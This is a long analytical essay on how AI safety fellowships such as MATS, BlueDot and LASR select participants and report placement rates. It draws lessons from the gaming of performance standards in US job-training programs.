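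Kidd's other defense was that mentors choose the fellows, and MATS staff do not. "Mentors, not fellows, are MATS' main client," he wrote. Mentors volunteer their time, the top ones want to work only with the best people, and MATS has no way to make them accept anyone else. If he is right, MATS could not admit many people from group B even if its staff wanted to. Mentors also have no obvious stake in the program's placement rate, so they would probably prefer strong candidates even without pressure from funders.

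However, MATS decides which applicants most mentors see. According to an unsigned overview of selection at MATS (2026), a language model screened the roughly 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 round and graded their materials against rubrics. About 600 went on to the mentors, who ranked those who had applied to them. The mentors were free to choose, but only after MATS had removed nearly three-quarters of the applicants.

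Two features of this process favor people already close to the field. For empirical research, half of the score came from research skills, and MATS multiplied this part by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the work they applied for. A good physicist who was new to AI could lose a lot of points this way, and would probably have a low p₀. Among references, those from AI safety organizations best predicted which applicants mentors would rank. People with such references have already worked with someone in the field, so they probably have a higher p₀ as well as a higher p₁. Neither feature is necessarily a mistake, since a mentor with twelve weeks may get much more done with someone who knows the subject.

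Coding test scores give a better idea of whether admissions reward the right things. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, part of the same unsigned analysis, covers three earlier cohorts. In a random pairing of an accepted applicant with a rejected one, the accepted applicant had the higher coding score 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But among the fellows, the scores had almost no relation to how mentors rated their work, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

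Coding scores did not help to predict mentors' ratings within the admitted group. Admissions may therefore have favored a skill that is easy to assess but did little for research. Selecting for that skill could still raise the placement rate, because it would help people pass employers' own tests. However, mentors rated only those who got in. Applicants with low coding scores presumably needed other strengths to be admitted, and this alone can hide a real benefit of coding ability, so the finding doesn't establish that coding is unimportant for research.

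Nothing else predicted mentors' ratings well either. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, a model using several features of each application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings across the three cohorts, with fewer than 70 fellows in each. If applications are such a poor guide to how good someone's work will be, they are probably an even worse guide to how much that person will gain from the program. A program that wanted to admit people with a large gap between p₁ and p₀ would therefore have trouble finding them.

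The analysis uses mentors' ratings, not placements, as the benchmark for good selection, so it provides no evidence that MATS picks people to improve its placement rate. But a rating reflects how good a fellow is, not how much the program improved them, so selecting for high ratings could favor the same people as selecting for placements. Competition also favors people who are easy to place. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Unless the extra applicants were all weak, the people admitted in 2025 probably had better alternatives to the program than those admitted in 2022.

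### Employers and exceptional participants

Selecting candidates may be useful in itself. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, one commenter argued that programs save employers the work of finding and assessing candidates. Another compared a place on a competitive program to a degree from a prestigious university, a credential that helps organizations with few staff to spare for recruiting. Thomas-Walters agreed that screening is useful, and wrote that even a program that adds no placements could save the field a lot in search costs. She suggested a rough way to measure the savings, which is to ask hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

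If employers benefit in this way, a high placement rate is partly a sign of success. But a fellowship is an expensive way to screen candidates. At MATS, the stipend and computing budget alone come to $27,000 per fellow, and an employer could give applicants a coding test for far less. Most of its value as a screen would have to come from showing what an employer can't easily test, such as how someone handles three months of research, which a mentor may be able to describe in a reference. That reference can also cause displacement by putting a fellow ahead of an equally good candidate who never had a mentor.

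A few participants might produce most of a program's impact. A commenter who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, wrote that a course of 15 is run mostly for its three best participants. By a rough estimate, those three often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If so, an average placement rate is a poor guide to a program's worth, and so is any comparison that focuses on people who barely got in.

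The commenter also said that people near the bottom of the admitted group had never turned out to be among the best. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the ratings had no predictive value, the lowest-rated person in a course of 15 would turn out to be the best only about once in 15 courses. A program could easily run for years without seeing that happen.

Thomas-Walters answered that the argument about exceptional participants supports the opposite conclusion, because the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found a role in AI safety without a fellowship. Their impact may be large, but the program can take credit for only a small part of it. Suppose one person in a cohort of 60 has as much impact as the other 59 combined. That person accounts for half of the program's effect only if the program raised their chance of finding a role in AI safety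 by as much as it raised the others' chances on average.

This is a good answer for entry into the field, but a program can also change what someone does after entering it, which p₀ does not capture. Hobbhahn might well have worked on AI safety without MATS, yet he says that Apollo Research would not exist without it. The founder of another organization, Timaeus, made a more modest claim in the alumni survey, saying that something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway but that MATS accelerated it by more than a year. For people like these, the program's contribution depends on how it changed their work, which even a perfect estimate of added placements would not measure.

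### Selection in US job training

There is little evidence on how placement targets affect admissions to AI safety programs, but much more from US job-training programs. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) studied the system that grew out of the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. More than 600 local centers offered poor people classroom training, subsidized work and help looking for a job. States judged the centers largely by how many participants had jobs when they left the program or 13 weeks later, and by their wages. A center that did well could add as much as 20 to 30 percent to its regular budget. Staff could not take the money as bonuses, but centers valued it because they could spend it flexibly.

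Fellowship funders will recognize the reasons for using these measures. They were cheap to collect and arrived soon enough for managers to use, whereas estimating the effect of training takes years and leads to arguments about method. The federal government also gave states a statistical model to adjust the targets for differences in local conditions and participants. This adjustment reduces the reward for choosing people who are easy to place, but only for characteristics that the model includes.

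Critics accused the centers of cream skimming, a term Heckman and colleagues use for selecting people who will help meet short-run goals instead of those who will benefit most in the long run. This corresponds to choosing people for a high p₁, regardless of their p₀.

The evidence that centers did this is mixed. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) used data from Tennessee to estimate that the placement rate would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if participants had been a random sample of eligible people. So selection may have added about 9 percentage points, which is modest but would help a center close to its target. But staff were not responsible for all of this selection. Heckman and colleagues point out that many eligible people had steady low-wage jobs and never applied.

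To separate the choices of staff from those of applicants, Heckman and Smith followed people through the stages of entry at four centers. Accepted applicants were less likely to be enrolled if they were black, had not finished high school, came from poorer families or had not worked recently. Staff had the most influence at this stage, so this is fairly good evidence of cream skimming. But the least educated were also less likely to have heard of the program, which had little to do with the staff.

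At the center in Corpus Christi, Texas, however, Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber found strong evidence that caseworkers favored applicants with low expected earnings, though the performance standards rewarded the reverse. The caseworkers apparently preferred to help the people who were worst off, and showed only a weak tendency to choose those who would gain most. This was one center among hundreds, but its staff clearly followed their own idea of the mission despite a financial incentive not to.

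The pressure was stronger on the organizations that did the training. In Cook County, Illinois, the center paid outside providers through contracts with performance targets. When it awarded new contracts, it gave the most weight to a provider's cost per placement in earlier ones. It also set its providers much higher targets than its own, in case some of them failed. An AI safety program that depends on a funder with a strict target might put similar pressure on its own partners, though there is no evidence of this.

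Later work broadly confirms that incentives affect who gets in. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, concluded that most of the evidence shows performance systems leading to cream skimming and other strategic responses without raising the average effect of training. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, studied incentives that increased the reward for enrolling people from particular demographic groups. Caseworkers enrolled more people from those groups, including some who performed less well. This curbed cream skimming between groups, but caseworkers could still favor the easiest cases within a group. In other social services, Koning and Heinrich (2013) report some evidence that performance-based contracts raise measured performance, but write that distortions often accompany them.

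Cream skimming did less harm than its critics feared, because the effect of training didn't differ much between easy and hard cases. An experiment at 16 centers randomly divided accepted applicants between a group that could use the services and a control group that could not for 18 months. Heckman and colleagues compared the two groups' earnings, assuming that training would not change anyone's earnings rank. For women, the gain was zero up to the 20th percentile of earnings and then roughly constant up to the 90th. A center that served only the bottom fifth would therefore have achieved very little, for the same reason that group C adds so few placements in the ten-seat example.

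Comparisons by education, work history and welfare receipt also showed few clear differences in how much people gained. The samples were too small to rule out sizable differences, but the best estimate is that choosing people who were easy to place had little effect on efficiency. Heckman and colleagues conclude that objections to the practice have to rest on fairness.

The short-run measures did worse. Heckman and colleagues divided participants into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, race and education. Across these subgroups, they compared the measures that states rewarded to the program's estimated effect on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. Many of the relationships were negative, meaning that subgroups that scored higher on a measure tended to gain less from the program. In one typical comparison, hourly wages at the end of the program explained only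 about 3% of the variation in earnings gains. Outcomes measured three months later were usually even worse predictors. The best result was for men, whose employment at this follow-up was associated with somewhat larger earnings gains.

Estimates of the gains for small subgroups are noisy, which would weaken the relationship even if the measures were good. Still, of the five other studies that Heckman and colleagues review, three were strongly negative and two were mixed. In a 2011 book chapter, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith again found that short-run outcomes did not predict long-run effects. They also found that cream skimming did little harm and perhaps brought a small gain.

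One likely reason is that good training often leads to more training. Someone who goes back to school after a course has no job at the 13-week follow-up but may earn much more later. The same can happen in AI safety when a fellow starts a PhD or spends a year learning a new method. The most favorable study in the review covered a program that prepared fairly similar people for a single occupation, so further schooling played little part. A short engineering bootcamp may resemble that program more than a research fellowship does, so its early placements may be a better guide to its effect.

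The finding that cream skimming does little harm may not apply to AI safety, though. That finding depends on training having a similar effect on most people's earnings, while many people in AI safety believe that a few researchers matter far more than the rest. If they are right, choosing the wrong ten people could do much more harm than it did in job training, and so could refusing to choose the strongest.

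The caseworkers in Corpus Christi wanted to help the worst off, which countered the pressure from performance standards to choose people who were easy to place. At MATS, staff and mentors want the strongest applicants, who are also likely to be the easiest to place. Their sense of mission offers less protection against choosing people with a high p₀, because a placement rate would favor the same applicants. This also makes distortion harder to detect, since staff who cared only about research and staff who cared only about their program's figures could admit nearly the same people.

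A program concerned with its placement rate and one concerned with added placements would differ most over applicants of equal ability. Suppose one applicant already knows several hiring managers in the field and another knows nobody. The first program should prefer the applicant with connections, while the second should usually prefer the newcomer, unless it has evidence that people who already know the field get more out of the course.

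## How placements are defined and counted

To report a placement rate, a program has to decide which roles count as AI safety work, whom to include in the denominator, when to check what people are doing, and how to treat those who don't answer. The field has no shared rules for these decisions, so a program can change its rate substantially without changing whom it admits or what it teaches.

### One cohort, many placement rates

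Suppose 30 people start a research fellowship and 27 finish it. Six months later the program surveys everyone who finished, and 18 reply. Six of them have full-time jobs on AI safety teams. Two have started PhDs on safety topics, two are doing independent research on short grants, and two are engineers working on an AI company's products. The other six are still looking or have gone back to their old work.

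| Roles that count | Share of the 30 who started | Share of the 27 who finished | Share of the 18 who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety jobs (6) | 20% | 22% | 33% |
| Also PhDs and independent research (10) | 33% | 37% | 56% |
| Also other jobs at AI companies (12) | 40% | 44% | 67% |

The program could defend any of these figures. Someone who leaves in the first week has hardly taken part, so including them may seem unfair. A PhD student working on alignment is doing safety research, and MATS counted independent researchers as working on alignment in its alumni survey. Even the product engineers might move to their company's safety team later. But a funder who sees 67% from one program and 20% from another can't tell whether the first did better or both had the same results.

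Dividing by the 18 people who replied gives an accurate placement rate only if the other 12 did equally well. As in the MATS survey, the missing answers leave a wide range of possible rates: under the broadest definition, the true share of the original 30 could be as low as 40%, if none of the 12 were placed, or as high as 80%, if all of them were.

The program could narrow this range by looking people up on LinkedIn, but that can introduce a new error. Suppose it finds two of the 12 missing people in safety jobs and learns nothing about the other ten. If it adds just those two to the respondents, its rate rises to 14 out of 20, or 70%, even though finding only two safety jobs among 12 people suggests, if anything, a lower rate.

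When a program counts placements matters at least as much. On the last day of the fellowship, perhaps only two people had signed a contract, which is 7% of those who started. Suppose the same 18 people reply again a year after the first survey. Three of the six who had no role in the first survey have found safety jobs, while the two independent researchers have run out of money and returned to software engineering. Under the broadest definition, 13 of the 18 now have a qualifying role, or 72%. If the program instead counts everyone who has ever had one, the rate is 83%, and it can't fall for this group even if all of them later leave the field.

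Programs also count placements at different times. ARENA counted jobs on the last day of its course, BlueDot's headline claim covers six months, and other programs give no date.

### What 17 programs publish

An outsider can rarely find out how a program made these choices. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety and with no stake in the programs, audited 17 of them in 2026. They included MATS and other research fellowships, policy fellowships, ARENA's bootcamp and BlueDot's online courses. She used AI to run the initial search and extract findings, then checked every figure against the live page.

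None of the 17 programs had published any comparison group, such as rejected applicants, similar people who had never applied, or people turned away at random. Programs that discussed the counterfactual relied on asking participants about it. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims, and only two published caveats alongside their headline figure. One gave a cost per outcome that included overheads. None had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began.

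Her manual check would catch a figure that the AI had misread or invented. It would be less likely to catch omissions, because a report that the search missed would leave no figure to check. The zeros are therefore less reliable than the quotations. But Kidd, replying for MATS, did not dispute the lack of a comparison group. He wrote that MATS had no good way to measure its counterfactual effect on a useful timescale. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, was more pessimistic in 2024. He wrote that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organizers will never know which later steps people took because of the course.

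Since the audit, BlueDot Impact has continued to advertise on its home page, without explanation, that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months. It also says there that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that only a few thousand people are "working to make AI go well". If the 25% applied to all alumni, at least 2,500 of them would have landed such roles, a surprisingly large share of that workforce. The figure more likely describes only some graduates, or includes roles outside AI safety, since BlueDot also teaches biosecurity.

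In an older job advertisement, BlueDot Impact estimated that it had trained about 5,000 people since 2022 and that around 1,000 of them, or 20%, were in high-impact jobs. This may be consistent with the 25% figure, since the 20% counts people who held such jobs at the time and the 25% counts people who found roles within six months. Without definitions, nobody outside BlueDot can reconcile the two.

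LASR Labs runs a 13-week program in London in which teams of three or four people write a research paper. In its recruitment post for winter 2027, it claims that 90% of alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". It doesn't give the number of alumni, a date or a definition. It used the same percentage in its recruitment post for summer 2026 and in a post before that. Either each new group of alumni did about as well as the previous ones, or nobody recalculated the figure.

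It is also unclear who is counted in the 90%. After naming some employers, the oldest post added that "many more" alumni had continued working with their supervisors. LASR's cohorts have 12 to 16 people, so the remaining 10% is only one or two people per cohort, too few to be the "many more" alumni. The 90% therefore probably includes some alumni whose work with a supervisor was not a regular job. The newest post drops the word "more" and mentions alumni doing safety research in PhD programs. Counting these alumni may be reasonable, but an applicant who hopes to be hired quickly would want to know how many there are.

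Talos prepares people for careers in European AI policy. Thomas-Walters found its placement figure, "70% of our alumni (58/83)", only in an appeal for donations. Talos at least gave the counts behind the percentage. An earlier appeal by Talos Network set goals for 2030 of more than 400 graduates and more than 200 people moved into AI policy careers, a placement rate of about half. The target may have been cautious, or the 70% may include roles that the target leaves out.

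Talos also uses "placement" for a stage of its fellowship in which fellows spend four to six months at a think tank or another organization working on AI policy. Talos pays for these posts, according to the Centre for Future Generations in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. Talos has told donors that €20,000 funds one for six months. Fellows in these posts do AI policy work, but a placement rate that included the posts would partly measure how much Talos spends on its own fellows. Thomas-Walters does not report whether the 58 include any of them.

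She noticed that the highest rates tended to appear in the least informative documents. LASR and Talos had not published impact reports, while MATS and ARENA had, and these two gave lower placement rates and discussed the limitations of their figures. Several organizations also gave contradictory figures, such as one placement rate on a page about their accomplishments and another on a recruitment page. She didn't name them, and she assumed no bad intent because figures change as new evidence comes in and old pages stay online.

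BloomTech, a coding school formerly known as Lambda School, advertised much higher job placement rates than it reported to its investors. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, issued an order against the school and its chief executive, Austen Allred. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024), BloomTech claimed between 2017 and 2019 that 86% of its students were hired within six months, and later advertised rates of at least 71%. Its private reports to investors used more accurate methods and consistently showed rates closer to 50%. For 2020 graduates, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30%. Allred also announced a 100% placement rate for one cohort, then acknowledged in a private message that the sample was one student.

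BloomTech and Allred accepted the order without admitting or denying these findings. The comparison with AI safety programs is limited, because BloomTech was a for-profit school charging about $20,000, whereas MATS and LASR pay their participants, and Thomas-Walters did not accuse any program of deception. But readers could not have discovered the lower rates from BloomTech's advertisements alone, and BlueDot's and LASR's claims give readers no more information to check them with.

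### Rigor, money and what funders see

Thomas-Walters wrote that rigor "appears to run inversely to funding". She mainly contrasted AI Safety Camp, whose published assessment included even its least flattering estimate, with the much richer BlueDot. She saw this as a common pattern, but she did not rank all 17 programs by money and rigor, and some don't fit. According to Kidd, MATS has the most money of the 17, yet Thomas-Walters considered it one of the most transparent. Like BlueDot, Talos had published no impact report, though it probably has far less money, with a projected budget of €2.5 million for 2026.

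Kidd replied that poorly funded programs have more reason to commission assessments, which explains the pattern but doesn't deny it. The reply also reflects somewhat poorly on funders, because it implies that a program can raise a lot of money without publishing solid evidence.

Kidd also doubted that an independent assessment would necessarily be better than Coefficient's internal ones. A commenter objected that almost everyone accepts independent evaluation as better, and that Coefficient's job is to choose among grants, which differs from measuring what an organization achieved. Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but thought it would need serious expertise in AI safety strategy, which is hard to hire.

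Funders may have seen evidence that an audit of published material would miss. ML4Good, a bootcamp organizer that was not among the 17, had used an impact assessment in a funding application but published it only after the audit prompted it to. ML4Good says the assessment included a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats, and that it chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the courses ran. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good planned to include one for its next cohort.

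The audit shows that public reporting is weak, but not that funders are equally uninformed. It also contains no evidence that any program changed its admissions, curriculum or use of staff time to improve a figure. The undefined terms are slight evidence against such changes. A funder that paid for placements would probably insist on a clear definition, so a claim as loose as "impactful roles" is more likely to be marketing than the basis of a large grant.

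A program's staff can work toward a number even if no funder demands it. BlueDot said in the job advertisement that it planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles in 2025 and to raise $30 million. Once a program has such a target, the definition of a suitable role can influence its staff's daily work.

### When the definition changes the program

One commenter on the audit advised programs to stop worrying about whether they worked, and instead to define a short-term performance metric and hire a talented manager with an incentive to improve it. A research fellowship that took this advice might choose as its metric the share of fellows with a job in AI safety six months after the program ends.

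A fellow who finishes in August and wants to do a doctorate will typically apply around December and start the following September. At six months they have no position, so the manager counts them the same as someone who has given up on the field. A fellow who spends a year on an unfunded research question is counted the same way. This would give the manager a reason to recommend jobs over doctorates, or to replace the last two weeks of research with interview practice. That would be good advice for some fellows, but it could harm those whose best work depends on several years of further study, and the manager's figure would not show the harm.

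Six months is also early for the results that MATS values most. Kidd wrote that new research organizations, leading roles at safety organizations and field-defining research typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program. Counting later would include more of these results, but staff would wait longer to learn whether a change to the program had worked, and would probably lose touch with more alumni.

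LASR describes itself as a good fit for people who want to join technical AI safety teams within the next year. That description favors candidates who plan to take a job soon, but there is no sign that a metric led LASR to adopt it. A program can legitimately specialize in preparing people for jobs, and saying so helps applicants choose.

A program's incentives depend on which roles it counts as placements. The easiest method is to count anyone who lists a suitable employer on LinkedIn. At a company that both develops AI and does safety research, an engineer who makes the next model more capable then counts the same as one who tests it for dangerous behavior. A program using this definition could raise its placement rate by teaching general machine-learning engineering and preparing people for coding interviews, even if fewer of them ended up working on safety.

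Some of those placements might even do harm. People in the field disagree about the value of whole areas of work. Kidd gave the example of RLHF, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Some people consider it good for safety and others consider it bad. Two funders who agreed on how many people a program had placed could therefore still disagree about whether it had helped.

A narrow definition avoids part of this problem but creates others. If only jobs at a short list of established safety organizations count, a program has less reason to help someone start a new organization or take safety expertise into a government department. It may also send more people to compete for the same jobs. These organizations are likely to attract many strong applicants, so displacement could be higher there than in jobs that don't count.

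Programs that give people money after training also have to decide whether the resulting work counts as a placement. Talos pays for posts, and BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to move into the field. Such support may be what a good candidate needs, but if these positions count, a program can buy placements and would be tempted to keep paying until the date of the count. Requiring someone else to pay the salary would prevent this, but it would also exclude independent researchers whom the program was right to support.

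Direct evidence that a counting date can change behavior comes from the US job-training centers set up under the 1982 act. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how the government kept changing its measures as the centers learned to game them. Under the previous program, centers could decide when to close a participant's case, and some kept cases open for two or three years after last contact. The new rules measured employment on the day a case closed, but required centers to close it within 90 days of the last training.

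Centers used those 90 days to raise their reported employment rates. On average, they closed the cases of people who already had jobs immediately after training. If someone without a job found one within the 90 days, they closed the case as soon as the work began. Otherwise, they waited until the last day. If centers had measured everyone on the day training ended, employment rates would have been about 20 percent lower on average.

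Centers also timed the closure of unemployed people's cases around the end of the financial year, which is hard to explain as harmless bookkeeping or patience with people who needed time. A center just above its target could protect that year's award by holding these cases over to the next. A center comfortably above its target, or too far below to reach it, could close them at once and start the new year with fewer likely failures. The centers that timed closures most had the smallest earnings gains per participant. Courty and Marschke infer that timing closures took resources away from training, and their more detailed study, *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), also found that gaming harmed the program's true goal. However, badly run centers may have both trained people poorly and had more reason to manipulate dates.

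In 1990 the government began checking employment over the three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke later asked managers at 16 centers how they had responded. Of the 11 who answered this part of the survey, nine reported staying in touch with participants or employers, or providing services, during those three months. One center phoned participants in week 10 and urged those without work to find a job by week 13. Another offered childcare, transportation and clothing allowances, but only through week 13. The managers mostly answered from memory, and some of this help may have kept people in work for much longer. An AI safety program that knew its funder would check employment at six months could easily do something similar, such as contacting unemployed alumni in month five and extending a grant until month seven.

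In 1990 the government also dropped a cost measure that divided a center's spending by the number of participants who had jobs when their cases closed. Since budgets were fixed, a center could improve its result only by getting more people into jobs by then. Officials said that using cost standards to award incentives had discouraged longer-term training, though sellers of expensive classroom courses had also lobbied for the change.

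Thomas-Walters treats publishing a cost per outcome as good practice, and funders should want to know that figure, but ranking programs by it is risky. If two programs place the same number of people, the one that spends more on a longer course will look worse, even if its graduates do better research for years afterward.

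## Participant numbers, cohort size and program length

Cost per participant is even easier to improve than cost per placement, because it doesn't depend on anyone finding a job. A program can lower it by admitting more people at once, finishing sooner, moving online, dropping stipends or giving each person less help, whether or not the change is wise. Some of these changes may be wise, since a remote course reaches people who can't move to London or Berkeley, and some stipends go to people who would have come without one.

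### What a shorter program gives up

Suppose a fellowship can fund 480 fellow-weeks a year, enough for 40 people to stay 12 weeks or 80 people to stay six. Suppose also that fellows spend their first four weeks learning the tools and choosing a question, and that every later week adds one unit of lasting value.

| Length | Fellows | Value per fellow | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 40 | 8 | 320 |
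| 6 weeks | 80 | 2 | 160 |

Halving the length doubles the headcount and halves the cost per participant, but total value also falls by half because fellows gain slowly in the first four weeks. In general, halving the length and doubling the headcount lowers total value if each fellow gains less than half as much. If the early weeks were the most useful, the shorter version would produce more total value. For example, if a fellow's gain grew with the square root of the number of weeks, the 12-week version would produce about 139 units in total and the six-week version about 196.

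A fellowship may well have a slow start and diminishing returns later, in which case an intermediate length is best. Cost per participant can't help staff find that length, because it is always lower for a shorter program.

People who hire from these programs want different program lengths for different purposes. In 2023 MATS wrote that it offers a four-month extension because two months is sometimes too short to identify promising researchers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that even three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

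But some organizations also suggested four-week trials purely for assessing candidates, which would screen four to five times as many people but produce less research. Cutting a program from 12 weeks to four only triples the number of places, so the rest of the increase would have to come from another change, such as lighter mentoring. The suggestion is still reasonable, since an employer may need only a month to see whether someone fits its team.

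Some fellowships offer extensions, which raise their cost per participant. In the discussion of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd wrote that MATS had accepted 75% of its latest cohort into a six-month extension. Pivotal (2026) offers nine weeks of research in London with a stipend of £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, and up to six months of further funding for strong projects. At the weekly rate of the £6,000 stipend, a full extension would add about £17,000 per fellow without increasing the number of participants.

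Remote delivery is harder to judge. SPAR, a research program that people can join remotely and part-time without a stipend, accepted about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd said he would bet that the average research impact of SPAR participants was significantly lower. He may be right, but SPAR's total impact would be smaller only if its average were below about a third of MATS's. Even then, SPAR could do more good per dollar because it saves the cost of stipends. Kidd suggested following the participants of several programs over time to compare the programs.

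Mentoring is probably the easiest thing for a program to cut without outsiders noticing. A mentor with six hours a week can give three fellows two hours each or six fellows one hour each. According to the people MATS interviewed, a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. MATS mentors volunteer their time, so the budget doesn't show how much of it each fellow gets, and cost per participant leaves out one of the scarcest inputs.

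### More junior researchers than people to supervise them

In spring 2026 a field-builder who had been in AI safety for four months reviewed the posts and documents she could find about the field's hiring needs from about the previous three years. She also interviewed five senior operations professionals and talked to several other people in the field. Her review includes an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Two years earlier, MATS had put the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 500.

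She didn't show how she calculated the estimate. Kairos and the research center Constellation used the same range when they announced a new program that April, also without a breakdown. The two figures probably come from one estimate. Spread over roughly 20 fellowships, it comes to 100 to 125 people each, far more than a small program like LASR trains in a cohort, so a few large programs must account for much of the total. Some people also attend several programs, so the number of new researchers is presumably lower than the number of graduates.

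The reviewer reported from her own unpublished research that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many take fewer people than they have room for. This is evidence against strong pressure to raise participant numbers, because a program that cared mainly about those numbers would fill its empty places, which it could do quickly with so many applicants.

She mainly concluded that junior researchers are in much better supply than the people needed to supervise, employ and fund them. Her evidence about mentors came mostly from the MATS interviews, which MATS describes as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study. MATS trains junior researchers, so it had little to gain by reporting that employers struggle to absorb them. But according to Kidd, MATS accepted only 27% of applicants to mentor its winter 2026 round. So plenty of people are willing to mentor, and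 the shortage is of people MATS or an employer would trust to do it well.

The reviewer's evidence on operations staff and field-builders came from her interviews, forum posts by organizations that were trying to hire, and unpublished data. Her evidence on grantmakers came from Julian Hazell's estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and from statements by Coefficient Giving staff that they lacked the capacity to follow up on promising ideas. She warned that a few prolific sources, mainly MATS, Kidd and Coefficient's grantmakers, might have biased the results. In several cases, the people reporting a shortage were also recruiting for the role, so they knew the vacancies best but had a reason to encourage applicants.

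She was more cautious about founders. She suspected that the field could use more of them but found no solid evidence of a shortage.

If she is broadly right, headcount becomes a worse proxy as the field grows. When there are few supervised junior posts, an additional graduate is more likely to displace another candidate, but still adds one to the count. Someone who learns to run an organization's operations also adds one, even if hiring them lets the organization take on several researchers.

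### Why most programs train researchers

In 2025 a graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who haven't started university, argued that AI safety training focused too heavily on research. The writer had spent six months applying unsuccessfully to other fellowships, then about 30 hours studying the problem and talking to people in the field. More than 20 full-time fellowships existed, but only three were for non-researchers, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. In a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism had ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit.

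The writer thought that this imbalance sustains itself. Research fellowships admit people who are good at research and want to do it, and those people are then the most likely to stay in the field. Newcomers see that the established routes lead through research and follow them. When an organization later needs a manager, it may prefer a former research fellow to an experienced manager from a technology company, because the fellowship looks like proof of commitment. Someone who is excellent at government work but slightly too weak at research for a fellowship may never enter the field.

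A commenter who had done a lot of hiring objected to the hiring example. They would also have chosen the former fellow, but for a different reason. In their experience, a researcher can be taught to manage people adequately, but a manager can't be taught enough technical understanding to set research priorities. The writer replied that this had changed their mind. The objection weakens the argument about managers of researchers, but less so for jobs in communications or finance.

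Kairos and Constellation made a similar case in 2026 when they announced the Generator Residency, a three-month program for 15 to 30 generalists such as program managers, operators and future founders. They counted about seven non-research fellowships, with around 300 fellows that year. They reported, based on their own hiring and conversations with about 30 organization leaders, that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A non-research vacancy might attract hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five who meet the core requirements.

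The vacancies are better evidence than the number of fellowships. Kairos and Constellation also estimated that a few hundred people work in non-research roles, compared with a few thousand researchers. The ratio of non-research fellows to research fellows is roughly the same, so AI safety is training people roughly in proportion to its existing jobs.

Neither account blames metrics. The Non-Trivial graduate mainly blamed habit and prestige, and suggested the system had stayed inefficient because it faced little competitive pressure. Kairos and Constellation pointed to the lack of a career ladder, a way for beginners to prove themselves, and any route to a job other than personal contacts. They did say young people choose research fellowships because these are legible, but they meant legible to employers, not to funders.

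In his essay, Kidd also blamed status and pay, which he thought favored researchers over founders and field-builders. He thought funders were also to blame because they had held back the growth of new organizations, sometimes deliberately, which is the opposite of rewarding large numbers.

Placement targets are unlikely to explain the imbalance. If employers can't fill their non-research vacancies, a program that trains people well for those roles should be able to report excellent placement rates. Headcount doesn't explain much either, since the few non-research fellowships had far more applicants than places. At most, a funder who counts all participants alike gives programs no reason to change which roles they train people for.

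### Growth and the quality of the field

Some people worry about faster growth even if every new researcher finds a job. According to Kidd, an influential 2022 memo opposed "mass movement building" and warned that it would lower the field's average quality.

By the following year, critics were accusing training programs of growing the field too quickly. MATS grouped their concerns into three: too few jobs, more people working to make AI systems more powerful, and too many newcomers who were naive or deferred to their mentors. It accepted that all three were real problems and explained what it was doing about them.

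MATS pointed out that three of its alumni had already started teams or organizations, including Apollo Research, that could hire others. It expected more employers and funders to appear as interest in AI grew. It also counted alumni who returned to universities or companies as successes if they did more work relevant to alignment or gained skills for a later job. This standard may be fair, but few outcomes would fail to meet it.

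MATS answered the concern about more powerful AI partly by saying that most of its fellows already had technical backgrounds and would probably have worked in AI anyway. It also deliberately put up barriers, such as paying much less than an industry internship and asking applicants hard questions about AI safety. These would have reduced the number of applicants, so MATS was giving up some growth to keep people who cared about the problem. At the same time, it had begun advertising more widely, including on YouTube and TikTok, and expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result.

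MATS then argued that one additional typical fellow working on safety would make up for five to ten additional typical researchers working on AI capabilities. A single safety researcher could therefore offset a cohort's producing five capabilities researchers, which MATS thought very unlikely. The conclusion depends heavily on that ratio, for which MATS gave reasons but no data. Two years later, Kidd estimated that about 2% of alumni worked on capabilities at leading AI companies, which supports the claim that such cases are rare.

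He was answering a commenter who had helped recruit people at AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020. The clearest effect the commenter could remember having was on a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. A headcount would include this person as one more participant.

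MATS tried to prevent deference by requiring every fellow to write a research plan one month into the in-person phase, explaining which danger the project addressed and how it would help. It also housed fellows with people from other research groups so they would hear opposing views. These measures become harder to maintain as a program grows, because someone has to read each plan and argue with its author.

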